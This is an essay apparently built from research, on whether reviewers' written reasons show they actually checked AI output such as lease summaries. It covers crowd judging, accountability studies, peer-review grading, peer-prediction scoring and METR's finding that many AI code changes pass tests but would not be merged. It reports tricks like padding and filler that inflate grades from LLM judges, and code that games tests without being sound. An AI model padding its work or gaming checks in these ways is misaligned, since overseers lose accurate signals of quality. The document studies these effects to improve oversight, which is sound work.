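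The overlap rule raised accuracy from 92% to 96% in the first experiment but lowered it in a larger one. Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2018), in *Crowd vs. Expert*, collected about 25,000 ratings of 5,000 pages on different topics. The majority agreed with the official assessors on 79.9% of pages without the rule and 77.9% with it. The studies differed in several ways, including how the researchers selected pages, so the reason for the reversal is unclear. An agency shouldn't discard a reviewer's verdict merely because she cites a clause that nobody else cited, since she may be the only one who read that far.

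The passages were more useful when someone read them. Kutlu and colleagues examined 200 pages where the crowd's majority disagreed with the official assessors, whose judgments served as the answer key. After judging the pages themselves, they sided with the assessors on only 51.5%. They attributed 21.5% of the disagreements to mistakes by the assessors and 20% to matters of opinion, such as how much information a page needs to count as relevant.

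In another version of the 2016 task, later workers saw the first worker's rating and passage, then confirmed or changed the rating and explained why. They corrected 82% of the first workers' errors and introduced no new ones. One first worker had rated a page "Definitely Not Relevant" to dog adoption but had copied a passage about dogs that needed new homes. The next worker noticed the contradiction and changed the rating. A reviewer who clicked "approve" by accident and pasted in clause 14.2 would give a colleague the same chance to catch her mistake. But the colleague would see the first verdict before forming her own, and experiments on doctors and machine advice have shown that this can bias people.

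### Judging one's own explanation a month later

When two people give different labels, one may have made a mistake, or both may have a defensible view. In *VARIERR NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to tell these cases apart by asking people to reconsider their own explanations. Four annotators (three master's students in computational linguistics and one of the researchers) labelled 500 pairs of sentences according to whether the first sentence made the second true (*entailment*), made it false (*contradiction*) or left it open (*neutral*). They could give a pair more than one label but had to explain each label in a sentence, and they wrote 1,933 explanations in total.

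At least a month later, the same four people saw all the explanations for each pair, including their own, without names, and said whether each one made sense for its label. Weber-Genzel and colleagues counted a label as an error if nobody who had given it still accepted their own explanation for it.

One pair was about preprints, a type of newspaper advertising material. According to the first sentence, a newspaper's price for them might be as low as 5 or 6 cents each. The second sentence was "Newspaper preprints can cost as much as $5."

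| Label | Explanation | Did its writer still accept it? | How many of the other three accepted it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper" | No | 0 |
| Neutral | The text says how low the price may be, but not how high | Yes | 3 |
| Neutral | The text gives no maximum price | Yes | 3 |
| Contradiction | "The context says 5 or 6 cents, not $5" | No | 2 |

Before the second round, the annotators appeared to disagree three ways. Afterwards only "neutral" remained. The explanation for "entailment" merely repeats part of the second sentence, and all four annotators rejected it, including its writer. "Contradiction" is a closer case. Its writer withdrew it, presumably after noticing that "as low as" sets a minimum, but two colleagues found it reasonable. Both "neutral" and "contradiction" would have been kept as a legitimate disagreement if the writer had stood by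 "contradiction", or if Weber-Genzel and colleagues had gone by the majority of the other annotators.

Annotators still accepted 88.6% of their own explanations and rejected or were unsure about the other 221. By the researchers' rule, 129 of the 878 different labels given to the 500 pairs were errors. Withdrawals were most common for "contradiction" (18%), followed by "entailment" (16%) and "neutral" (6%). The annotators were trained, worked carefully and spent about 26 hours each on the first round, so a busy reviewer might well withdraw more. But the researchers used pairs that had been chosen because people disagreed about them, and most facts in a lease are less ambiguous.

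An annotator may have withdrawn an explanation because reading three other people's explanations in the second round changed her mind, rather than because she had been careless. Standing by an explanation doesn't show that it was faithful either, because the annotators judged whether it supported a label, not whether it had led them to choose that label. The procedure is useful for finding reasons that don't hold up, but it can't detect when someone thought of a sound reason only after choosing the label.

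Hiding the names probably helped, because people in swap tests defended answers they had never chosen when the page presented those answers as theirs. VariErr's annotators might recognise their own sentences, but nobody asked them to defend a position. An agency could likewise remove the names from a few dozen review notes each quarter, shuffle the notes and return them to their writers. Each reviewer would get the lease, the summary and all the notes on it, and would mark which notes justified their verdicts.

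The other annotators could predict many of the withdrawals. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the labels by how few of the other three annotators accepted the explanations given for them. Of the 100 most doubtful labels, 47 were errors by the researchers' rule, while a random 100 would have included about 15. Ranking the labels by how few of 100 crowd workers had chosen them found only 35 errors, fewer than the ranking based on three people who had read the explanations. GPT-4, which also read the explanations, found 46.

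### Explanations that nobody gave

The second round took each annotator about 15 hours, which makes the method expensive. *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) replaced the annotators with language models. It gave four open models from the Llama and Qwen families the same 500 pairs and asked for every distinct explanation that could support each label. The models then scored the explanations from 0 to 1, and a label counted as an error if all its explanations scored below a threshold.

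The instructions allowed the models to skip any label they couldn't reasonably justify, but the models rarely did. Three of the four explained all three labels for essentially every pair, while the human annotators together explained an average of 1.76 labels per pair. Scoring removed some of the excess, but the best version still placed only 31 of the human-identified errors among its 100 most doubtful labels, fewer than GPT-4 had found when given human-written explanations.

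Generated explanations may be good enough for someone who only wants better training data. Zuo and colleagues trained small language models to predict how 100 people would divide between the three labels. Removing the labels that the large models rejected from the human data improved the predictions on one measure, while removing the labels that annotators had withdrawn made them slightly worse. On another measure, both kinds of removal generally made the predictions worse, but removing the withdrawn labels did more damage.

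Model-written explanations can't replace a reviewer's reason, because they don't come from a decision. An annotator who withdraws "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper" shows us that she chose a label and no longer has a reason for it. When a model gives its own explanation a low score, we learn only that it wrote a weak argument for a label it had been told to defend. A stronger model would write better arguments, but they still wouldn't be anyone's reasons. If a letting agency had a model fill in the "Reason" box, the model could write a fluent note for approving the 60-day summary and another for rejecting it, and neither would show whether the reviewer had opened the lease.

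### Answering for a decision

McDonnell's workers made better decisions when they had to supply a passage, but the reason may have been the extra reading rather than the expectation that they might have to justify their judgements to someone else. Psychologists call that expectation *accountability* and have studied its effects separately. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed this research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* and asked when accountability reduces bias, when it has no effect and when it makes bias worse.

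The effect of having to explain a judgment depends on what people know about their audience and when they learn they will have to explain it. People who know what the audience thinks tend to move towards its view instead of working out their own. People who have already committed themselves tend to look for arguments to defend their position. But people who learn in advance that they will have to explain themselves to someone whose opinion they don't know are more likely to look for weaknesses in their own thinking. Lerner and Tetlock add that the audience should be well informed, care about accuracy and have a legitimate reason to ask. Tetlock summarised the general result in an interview with Government Executive (2017): "Most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice."

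Many review forms don't meet these conditions. If the "Reason" box appears only after a reviewer has decided, she is already defending her decision when she fills it in. If she knows that the manager wants summaries out by noon, she also knows which decision will please him. It would be better to tell reviewers at the start of the day that a colleague who knows leases will ask about a few of their decisions, without saying which ones or what the colleague thinks of the model.

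Under *process accountability*, a reviewer answers for how she reached her decision, including which clauses she read and what she compared. Under *outcome accountability*, she answers only for whether the decision was right. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* reviews experiments that emphasise the benefits of process accountability, and also notes blind spots in that research. One weakness of process accountability is that a reviewer can follow a procedure without thinking, by opening the lease, copying a clause and ticking the box. Outcome accountability is harder to satisfy in this way, but it can punish bad luck and reward guesses. It also depends on finding out whether the decision was right, and a wrong notice period may not come to light for a year. An agency could measure results within days by seeding errors for reviewers to catch.

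### Instructions to verify

Experiments with automated aids show that telling people to check may achieve little. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes a simulated flying task in which a computer told students when to respond to gauges and points on a map. The students knew that the computer was sometimes wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. Even so, in one experiment they followed an average of 3.9 of the computer's six wrong instructions.

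Another experiment with 144 students compared several remedies. Some students were told they could check the computer's instructions against the gauges, and others were told they had to. A third group was also taught about the two errors of automation bias, which are acting on bad advice and missing problems the computer doesn't flag. Half the students saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction, and some worked in pairs.

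| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| Told that they could verify | 3.84 |
| Told that they must verify | 3.31 |
| Told that they must verify, and taught about the two errors | 2.59 |

Only the teaching led to a statistically reliable drop in the number of wrong instructions that students followed. The "Verify" prompt and the second person did not, and nothing reduced the number of events that students missed when the computer failed to announce them. A line at the top of a review form saying "Check every figure against the lease" may therefore change very little.

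Making people answer for their accuracy worked better, at least with students. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made participants accountable for different aspects of a similar task. Those accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds. The effect of accountability therefore depends on what people have to answer for, and a reviewer who has to justify only her speed has little reason to open the lease.

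The evidence from professionals is less encouraging. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, tested airline pilots in a flight simulator and found that making them accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people. Perhaps professionals who are already responsible for passengers' lives hardly notice an experimenter's request to justify themselves. A letting agent who deals with angry tenants may respond more like the pilots than the students.

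None of these studies involved language models. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, payment and feedback led chatbot users to reject more wrong answers. This came close to testing outcome accountability, but the users didn't have to justify their decisions to anyone. The experiment therefore supports measuring reviewers' results and giving them feedback, but it doesn't show whether requiring written reasons would have the same effect.

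### When explaining makes judgement worse

Having to give reasons can also make people's judgements worse. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Wilson and Schooler asked students to taste five strawberry jams that trained tasters had already ranked. Some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating the jams, while the others rated them without analysing their reasons. The average correlation with the experts' ranking was 0.11 for students who analysed their reasons and 0.55 for those who didn't. In a second experiment, students who analysed their reasons for choosing college courses also moved further from expert opinion.

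Wilson and Schooler argue that people asked for reasons focus on whatever is easy to put into words. A student may find a jam's lumps easier to describe than its flavour, then talk herself into an opinion based on the lumps. Her reason would be faithful, because the lumps did determine her rating, but the rating would be worse.

This complicates the accountability research. Knowing in advance that they will have to explain themselves is supposed to make reviewers think more critically, but it may also push them towards whichever decision is easiest to explain. The two findings conflict less if the effect depends on the kind of judgement. A notice period has a right answer and is easy to put into words, so a reviewer who concentrates on it will probably do better. Which of two accurate summaries a worried tenant would find easier to follow is harder to put into words, like the taste of jam.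 An agency could require a quotation for every factual check, but let reviewers rank the summaries for readability before asking for their reasons, or not ask at all.

Skilled people can also know things they cannot explain. Michael Polanyi, a chemist and philosopher, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was recognising a face, which most people can do without being able to say how. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, describe nurses who could tell that a premature baby was developing an infection before blood tests showed it. At first the nurses could not say what they had noticed. When interviewers took them through particular cases in detail, the nurses identified a range of signs, some of which were missing from the medical literature.

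Intuition isn't always this good. Kahneman and Klein, who began with opposing views, agreed that it should be trusted only when the situation contains regular patterns and the person has had long practice with good feedback. Confidence isn't a reason to trust an intuition, because people can feel equally sure when neither condition holds. The nurses saw many babies and soon found out which of them were ill. A lease reviewer who has seen hundreds of leases may well have a reliable sense of what notice periods are normal. Her sense of when a language model makes mistakes is less trustworthy, because she seldom learns which of her approvals were wrong, and the next version of the model may make different mistakes.

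### When the reason is missing

If a reviewer approves a summary of a lease but leaves the "Reason" box blank, the next person has no explanation to check or act on and can't tell from the record whether the reviewer opened the lease.

She may have left the box blank because she compared every figure and found nothing to quote, much as McDonnell's workers could find no passage to prove that a page was irrelevant. She may have recognised a problem she couldn't yet name, or she may have clicked without reading. Requiring text in every box would hide these differences, because a reviewer who read nothing could write "Figures checked" and look more diligent than one who recognised a problem but couldn't name it.

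Her past decisions can help separate these cases. Suppose that 12 in every 100 of the agency's summaries contain an error. If a second check finds errors in 30 of the 40 summaries she rejected without explanation, her hunches are worth acting on, and interviewing her about particular summaries might reveal what she is noticing. If 12 in every 100 of the summaries she approved without explanation also contain errors, her unexplained approval doesn't make a summary any less likely to contain one.

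## Peer reviews graded by other people

Rechecking a reviewer's past decisions shows whether she catches errors, but it requires reviewing the same items twice. Having someone read and grade her notes would take less work. Researchers have tested this kind of grading on scientific peer review, in which scientists recommend accepting or rejecting a colleague's paper and explain why. Peer reviewers judge papers rather than language models' outputs, but an editor reading a peer review is in much the same position as a manager reading a reviewer's notes. Both want to know whether the reviewer read the work closely without having to read it closely themselves.

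### Longer reviews, higher grades

In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) recruited 7,740 authors, reviewers and senior reviewers at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine-learning conference, to grade 9,870 reviews. Each grader read the review alongside the paper and gave the review an overall grade from 1 to 7. Graders also rated, on five-point scales, how far they agreed that the review showed understanding of the paper, covered everything it should, supported its judgements and gave constructive feedback.

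For an experiment, Goldberg and colleagues took one review of each of ten papers and lengthened it by hand without adding anything useful. They repeated the reviewer's summary in other sections, turned the form's headings into introductory sentences, wrote out multiple-choice answers in words and copied in the paper's abstract. The average length rose from 268 words to 755. Then 458 people who had reviewed other papers for the conference each graded one review, in either its original or its padded version, assigned at random.

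| Grade | Effect of padding |
|---|---|
| Overall (7-point scale) | +0.56, from 3.73 to 4.29 |
| Coverage (5-point scale) | +0.83 |
| Constructive feedback (5-point scale) | +0.37 |
| Support for judgements (5-point scale) | +0.31 |
| Understanding (5-point scale) | +0.25 |

If ties are split evenly, a padded review had a 64% chance of getting a higher grade than the original, where 50% would mean that padding made no difference. Grades for coverage rose most, although the padded reviews covered nothing new. Graders also thought the judgements were better supported, which is close to calling the reasons grounded, but the padding only repeated what was already there. Ten reviews are a small sample, and the graders might have taken more care if their grades had affected anyone. Still, they were experienced reviewers and had the paper in front of them. A lease reviewer who wanted a better grade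 for "Clear and accurate, approved" could probably get one by listing the summary's headings first.

### Disagreement and self-interest

Graders often disagreed about which of two reviews was better. When two people graded the same two reviews and neither rated them equal, they ranked the reviews in opposite orders about 30% of the time, compared with 50% for random grading. Reviewers at an earlier NeurIPS disagreed about papers almost as often, so grading the reviews was no more reliable than reviewing the papers.

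Goldberg and colleagues also estimated that about a third of the variation in outside graders' scores came from the quality of the review, a sixth from some graders being stricter than others, and half from one-off differences of opinion. Averaging three graders' scores would raise the share due to quality to about 60%. But "quality" here means whatever the graders agreed on, and averaging can't remove a bias they share, such as a preference for long reviews.

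Authors were especially poor judges of reviews of their own papers. Goldberg and colleagues found 418 cases in which an author had graded two reviews of their own paper, one recommending acceptance and the other rejection. The two reviews were similar in length and had received similar grades from other people. On average, authors graded the favourable review 1.4 points higher. A letting agency should therefore be wary of having the notes graded by anyone who wants the summaries approved, such as the model's supplier or a manager with a deadline.

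The grades do contain some information. Goldberg and colleagues cite an earlier study in which reviewers for a medical journal assessed a fictitious manuscript with known flaws. Editors tended to give better grades to reviews that reported more of the flaws. An agency that plants errors in summaries could count how many each reviewer catches instead of grading the reviewer's notes, but this wouldn't help it judge notes on summaries without planted errors.

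A narrower question might make grading more reliable. VariErr's annotators only had to say whether a one-sentence explanation supported a label, and auditors ask whether an outsider could follow the file. Graders have little reason to reward length when they answer either question.

### Scoring a note by what it predicts

*Peer prediction* avoids human graders. Two people review the same item independently, and each earns a score for how well their report helps predict the other's. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed the method in 2005 for simple reports such as "good" or "bad". *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) extended it to written reviews by using a language model to make the predictions.

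A language model can estimate the probability of any text by working through it one token at a time and multiplying the probabilities. To score reviewer A, software gives the model A's review and a synopsis of the item, such as the paper's abstract. It then calculates how likely the model thinks reviewer B's actual review is:

score of A = log P(B's review | A's review, synopsis)

A has no influence over how well the synopsis alone predicts B's review. Subtracting that prediction therefore leaves A's incentives unchanged and shows what A's review added:

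gain = log P(B's review | A's review, synopsis) − log P(B's review | synopsis)

Lu and colleagues prove that if B is careful and honest, and the model's predictions are accurate enough, A can expect to score highest by being careful and honest too. Before scoring, they have a model rewrite both reviews in a standard style, so that A's score depends less on sounding like B.

Suppose two reviewers check the lease summary that gives the wrong notice period, and one of them, B, writes that the lease requires only 30 days. To simplify the arithmetic, the example uses the probability that B objects to the notice period instead of the probability of B's whole note. Given only the summary, which serves as the synopsis, the model assigns a 5% probability to that objection. The numbers are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

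| A's note | Probability after adding A's note | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| "Rejected, clause 14.2 says 30 days" | 60% | log(0.60 / 0.05) = +2.48 |
| "Approved, covers rent, deposit and notice" | 5% | log(0.05 / 0.05) = 0 |
| "Clear and accurate, approved" | 4% | log(0.04 / 0.05) = −0.22 |

The summary matters most for the note about rent, deposit and notice. Without the summary, the model might assign B's objection a probability of 1%, because its input wouldn't show that the item was about a lease. A's note would supply that information and might raise the probability to 5%. A would then gain log(0.05 / 0.01) = 1.61 for repeating the summary's contents.

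Lu and colleagues tested the method on 300 papers submitted to the 2020 edition of ICLR, another large machine-learning conference. They replaced one human review of a paper with a review by GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 and scored it against another human review. Average scores fell with both models, but fell further with GPT-3.5, the weaker one. Including the abstract made the gap between people and GPT-4 about two and a half times as large, relative to the spread of the scores. But the scores varied so much that, even with the abstract, a human review would outscore GPT-4's only about 64% of the time. Peer prediction could help an agency compare two versions of its form across hundreds of notes, but it is too noisy to judge a single note.

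### When both reviewers take the same shortcut

A reviewer's incentive to be careful depends on the other reviewer being careful. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a paper on using language models in economic theory, notes that honesty is only one of many stable outcomes under peer prediction, and that reviewers can earn at least as much in uninformative ones.

Suppose both lease reviewers read only the first page and write that the tenant's name is misspelt. If the summary alone gives B's comment a probability of 2% and A's note raises it to 50%, A gains log(0.50 / 0.02) = 3.22, more than she scored for finding clause 14.2. If she reads the whole lease and cites clause 14.2 while B stops at the first page, her note leaves the probability of B's comment at 2% and she gains nothing. The synopsis doesn't prevent this, because it removes only the cues it already predicts. McDonnell's overlap rule had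 the same weakness, since it could discard the one worker who had found the right passage.

Later versions are harder to cheat in other ways. *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (2024) describes one that estimates how much information a review shares with another review of the same item. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares several such scores with simply asking a language model to grade a text against a reference. Its best new score splits the reference review into statements, asks a model whether the assessed text supports each one, and subtracts the support for statements about an unrelated item. A generic note such as "clear and accurate" scores almost nothing, because it supports statements about this lease and another lease about equally.

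Xu and colleagues tried to inflate the scores with tricks such as rewording, exaggeration and empty filler. The tricks raised the grades from each of the four models used as judges in 18 to 26 of 30 tests, and filler alone raised every judge's grades in at least one set of peer reviews. The tricks did not raise the new score in any of the 30 tests. The new score fell when the researchers replaced ICLR reviews with ones that a model had written from the abstract alone, but the judges' grades did not reliably fall.

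The judges did agree more closely with human ratings, with correlations of 0.46 to 0.63 on two sets of peer assessments, against 0.20 and 0.47 for the new score. But agreement with human graders is a doubtful goal, because the NeurIPS experiment showed that they reward some padding. Xu and colleagues used a fixed list of tricks, and they acknowledge that a model trained to raise the score might find others. Their tests also don't solve the problem of the first page, because two reviewers who take the same shortcut do share information.

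### Reviews written by a model

Two reviewers can also take the same shortcut by asking the same chatbot. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, had AI agents review 60 ICLR papers and measured how similar the reviews of each paper were. On a scale where 1 means the same content and wording, the agents' reviews averaged 0.88 and the conference's own reviews 0.81. Peer prediction could therefore reward two reviewers who both had a model write their reviews.

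In *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, Emi (2025) applied AI-detection software sold by the company Pangram to the reviews for ICLR's 2026 conference. The software classed 15,899 reviews as fully AI-generated and detected some AI involvement in more than half. It was also run on reviews for the 2022 conference, which were written before ChatGPT was released, and classed none of them as fully AI-generated.

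The 21% figure is uncertain, though. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compares Pangram's software with another detector on reviews of about 600 of the 2026 papers. Pangram's software classified 24% of the reviews as fully AI-generated, while the other detector classified only 5% that way. The other detector classified far more as human reviews polished by a model, so both detected AI involvement in most of the reviews. Their results differ on how often the model supplied the opinion as well as the wording.

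In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) also used Pangram's software, checking 10,389 reviews at the management journal *Organization Science* for AI writing. By early 2026, over 30% of reviews contained some. When the researchers compared reviews of the same manuscript and allowed for each reviewer's usual habits, they found that reviews with more AI writing discussed theory more and data less, and were much harder to read. Heavily AI-written reviews also covered a narrower range of topics. The researchers identified topics by counting words such as "mechanism" and "sample". This method is rough, but the results suggest that an editor who relied on these reviews would learn less about whether the data were sound. AI use in reviews had no detectable effect on whether papers were rejected, and Gartenberg and colleagues think editors probably ignored the AI-written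 reviews.

The effect on specificity is less clear. Abstracts submitted to *Organization Science* that had more AI writing also had more specific details, such as numbers. But the agents in Baumann and colleagues' experiment often reused stock questions. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in the conference's own reviews each appeared in fewer than 1%. A question such as "How does the method handle noisy data?" could be asked about hundreds of papers, even though it sounds specific to one. Among the conference's actual reviews, the fully AI-generated ones were also slightly more alike from paper to paper.

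AI reviews can also be good. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports on a trial at the AAAI-26 conference, which provided an AI review alongside the human ones. In a survey with 5,834 responses, respondents preferred the AI reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy, though Baumann and colleagues point out that they also thought the AI reviews more likely to contain technical errors. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) examines reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. One AI reviewer raised about 27% of the points human reviewers had made, and three together raised about 46%.

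### Why a specific note now proves less

A model that reads the lease can therefore write a reason grounded in it. That reason still helps whoever corrects the summary, but it is no longer evidence that a person opened the lease.

A reviewer's note is weaker evidence of checking when people who did not check could often have written one like it. Suppose 50 of an agency's 100 reviewers read the lease, and 40 of those 50 write a specific, true note. Without a language model, perhaps two of the other 50 also write one, by luck or by copying a colleague, so 40 of the 42 specific notes (95%) come from people who checked. If 30 of the other 50 instead use a chatbot to write a specific, true note, only 40 of the 70 specific notes (57%) come from people who checked. Each note is then much weaker evidence of checking, even though the careful reviewers have done nothing differently.

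A correct detail in the note that is missing from the summary used to suggest that somebody had looked at the lease, but now somebody may only have uploaded the lease to a model. If the same model writes both the summary and the note, it may misread the same clause both times.

### Finding out whether a person did the work

An agency might have a model grade the notes because human graders are slow and biased, but this could encourage reviewers to use models too. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) asked 208 online workers to write captions for 20 pictures, with a $1 bonus for each caption that ranked in the top 30%. They randomly told workers that either ChatGPT or a human graduate would judge their captions. Workers who expected ChatGPT pasted text into 20.1% of their captions, compared with 10.4% for those who expected a person. The ChatGPT group also wrote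 longer captions, which were lower in quality relative to their length.

The human graders in this experiment gave higher marks to longer captions and to those with pasted text. The workers were describing pictures rather than reviewing anything, and pasted text suggests, but doesn't prove, that a worker used an outside tool. Still, an agency that ranks its reviewers by how good their notes sound may reward those who wrote the least themselves.

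Almog and colleagues also asked workers whether they had used a tool like ChatGPT, and 13 said yes. They then offered each worker $1 for correctly predicting whether detection software would flag any of that worker's captions, and 29 predicted that it would. The 29 included 13 workers who had never pasted anything and half of the 26 who had pasted text into at least 18 captions. Neither the paste record nor the question was enough alone, because each missed people the other identified.

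Another option is to block pasting. Almog and colleagues cite an experiment on summarising text in which restricting copying and pasting cut the use of language models by about half. They did not try it themselves because they thought it might prompt workers to look for ways to cheat. A reviewer can also get around the block by retyping a chatbot's answer. A full keystroke record might show her typing without pauses or corrections, but Almog and colleagues tested only one such measure, the number of characters erased, and it did not differ between the groups.

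Some reviewers for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML agreed not to use language models. The organisers gave reviewers PDFs with a hidden watermark, designed to leave a trace in text that a model wrote from the file. According to Baumann and colleagues, the organisers flagged about 1% of all reviews as breaking the agreement and rejected 497 papers as a result. Baumann and colleagues still consider such a ban impossible to enforce, and a reviewer who typed her own questions into a chatbot without uploading the file could have avoided detection. ICLR allows reviewers to use models but requires them to disclose it and holds them responsible for what the model writes, though these rules don't show whether anyone checked the model's claims.

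None of these studies tested follow-up questions in person or questions about the item itself. Both would be easy to try. Soon after a reviewer submits a note, a colleague could ask her how the tenant must give notice under clause 14.2, without letting her look at the lease or the note. A reviewer who had read the clause might remember, while one who had only copied a chatbot's sentence about 30 days would have to guess. Careful people forget details too, especially after reviewing many leases in a day, so a wrong answer shouldn't count as proof that she didn't check. The agency could first ask such questions about summaries with planted errors, to see whether the reviewers who answer well also catch the errors.

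## Software maintainers who gave reasons for rejecting AI code

Asking a reviewer about clause 14.2 may show whether she read it, but not whether her objection justified rejecting the summary. Whether an objection justifies rejection is easier to study in software, because anyone can test some objections by running the code and many projects keep a public record of the changes they accepted. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used both tests and past decisions in a March 2026 study.

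### What the maintainers reviewed and recorded

Anyone can propose a change to an open-source project by submitting a *pull request*, which shows the lines of code they want to add or remove. The project's *maintainers* read the request, often discuss it with its author, and then *merge* the change into the project or close the request without merging it.

METR took its pull requests from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 projects. As Epoch AI explains, a model receives a description of the problem and the project's code from before the fix, and writes a change. Automated tests then check whether the change solves the problem without breaking anything that worked before, so nobody has to read the code.

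Four maintainers from three of these projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 changes written by five models, the newest of them Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Of these changes, 265 had passed the tests. The other 31 had failed, and METR used them as a rough check on whether the tests reject good work, which they did on only one of 27 problems. For each change, the maintainers recorded:

| Item | What the maintainer entered |
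|---|---|
| Decision | Accept or request changes |
| Reason code, if rejected | Core function (doesn't solve the problem, or has bugs), breaks other code, or code quality |
| Comments | Free text |
| Progress | How far the change had got towards an acceptable one, from 0 to 100% |
| Review time | How long the review took |
| Writing time | How long the maintainer would need to write a proper change from scratch |
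| Confidence | 1 to 10 |

METR paid the maintainers by the hour, plus a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly. The bonus gave them a reason to explain their decisions well, although the padded reviews at NeurIPS suggest that length alone might have helped them earn it.

The maintainers knew that people had written some of the changes, but not which ones. They may have guessed from the style, though knowing the author might have affected their decisions less than one would expect. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers judged code revisions labelled as human or AI work. The label had no clear effect on what they accepted. The developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex, much as hard-to-read programs had misled Wen and colleagues' evaluators.

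### Known-good changes as a control

A maintainer may reject a model's changes because they have serious faults or because the maintainer is hard to please. To tell these apart, METR included 47 *known-good items*, human-written changes that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only about 68% of them.

METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score would be:

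34% / 68% = 50%

The test scores needed no adjustment, because all the human-written changes passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24.2 percentage points higher on the tests than with the maintainers, or 34.9 points before the adjustment to the maintainers' scores. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the changes that pass the tests. The models had only one attempt at each problem, though, and human contributors can usually revise their work after feedback. Newer models may also do better.

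Dividing by 68% gives the correct number of good changes if maintainers never accept a bad one. Suppose 50 of 100 AI-written changes are good. Maintainers who accept 68% of good changes and no bad ones will accept 34, and dividing 34 by 68% gives 50. But if they also accept 10% of bad changes, 34 acceptances imply only about 41 good changes. Researchers can't use known-good items to measure how often reviewers accept bad work. They need known-bad items, such as the AI-drafted replies to patients with planted errors.

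The 68% is also imprecise, because it comes from only 47 changes. Its 95% interval runs from about 54% to 80%, so the adjusted score in the example could be from 43% to 63%. METR's published margins of error leave out this uncertainty.

### Why maintainers rejected work that their projects had merged

The maintainers turned down about 15 of the 47 human-written changes. The same maintainer might have accepted some of these on another day. METR can't estimate how often two maintainers would disagree, because it split the scikit-learn changes between two maintainers instead of giving both the same ones.

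Some of the changes were old, and standards may also have risen since the projects merged them. Or the maintainers may have lacked context. OpenAI points out that contributors and maintainers often settle the details of a change in a long exchange, so the description of the problem doesn't always match the merged code. A maintainer who reads such a change years later may object to something that made sense at the time. The maintainers also reviewed the code without the automated checks that projects normally run on a pull request. Finally, the criticism may have been sound, in which case the project should have asked for improvements before merging the change.

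Maintainers gave the human-written changes an average progress score of about 90%, and scored around 85% of them at 80% or higher, which leaves about seven below 80%. Even if they rejected all seven, they must also have rejected about eight that they considered at least 80% finished. In those cases they probably agreed with the original decision about most of the change and disagreed about the last step.

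The need for finishing touches doesn't explain most of the AI-written changes' failures. METR repeated its analysis and counted a change as successful if a maintainer rated its progress above 80%. Before any adjustment, the models still scored 23.8 points lower than on the tests. Many of their changes therefore needed more than finishing touches.

A rejection of a good change is weak evidence that the reviewer was careless. Readers need her comment to tell whether she found a fault that others had missed, applied a newer rule or simply preferred another style.

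### Reasons that running the code can settle

Reasons coded as "core function" or "breaks other code" are claims that someone else can test. If a maintainer writes that a function fails on an empty list, a colleague can run it on an empty list to check. Nearly all the changes had passed the benchmark's tests. When a maintainer said that one of these didn't work, either the tests had missed a bug or the maintainer was wrong, and a new test could show which.

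"Code quality" covers a wider range of reasons. Software can confirm that a line breaks the project's formatting rules, but whether code is too wordy is a matter of judgement. Some objections that sound like matters of taste are also practical. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task from a benchmark built by the AI company Cognition. The model had to write one function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the others directly. The result looks the same on the screen, so the code would pass an ordinary test. But if somebody later changes where the function sends warnings, the first line will go to the new place and the rest to the old one. A reviewer who objects to this is giving a specific, true and relevant reason for the decision, although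 running the current program won't confirm it.

The same benchmark separates *blockers*, which would stop a maintainer from merging a change, from lesser faults that only lower its score. A review form could include the same distinction. METR's form recorded the main reason but not whether a small correction would have been enough, and the progress score is only a rough indication of that.

Reason codes can still reveal differences between models that a count of rejections would hide. Maintainers accepted Claude 4 Opus's changes only slightly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but the codes show that many more of Opus's changes passed the tests and failed only on code quality. A developer would respond differently to poor code quality than to code that doesn't work. The codes' accuracy depends on how people assign them, though, and METR had to put some rejections in an "other" category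 because nobody had documented the reason.

Maintainers outside experiments also give reasons that mention no fault. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) sorted the reasons maintainers gave on 1,779 pull requests that projects had marked as "slop", meaning low-value AI-generated work. A pull request could have several reasons.

| Maintainer's reason | Pull requests | How someone else could check it |
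|---|---|---|
| The code doesn't build | 42 | Build it |
| Duplicates another open request | 76 | Compare the two |
| Doesn't fix the underlying problem | 64 | Usually by running a test |
| Breaks the project's AI policy | 141 | Read the policy and the request |
| The changes make no sense to the maintainer | 122 | Ask another maintainer |
| Looks AI-generated | 117 | No reliable way from the note alone |

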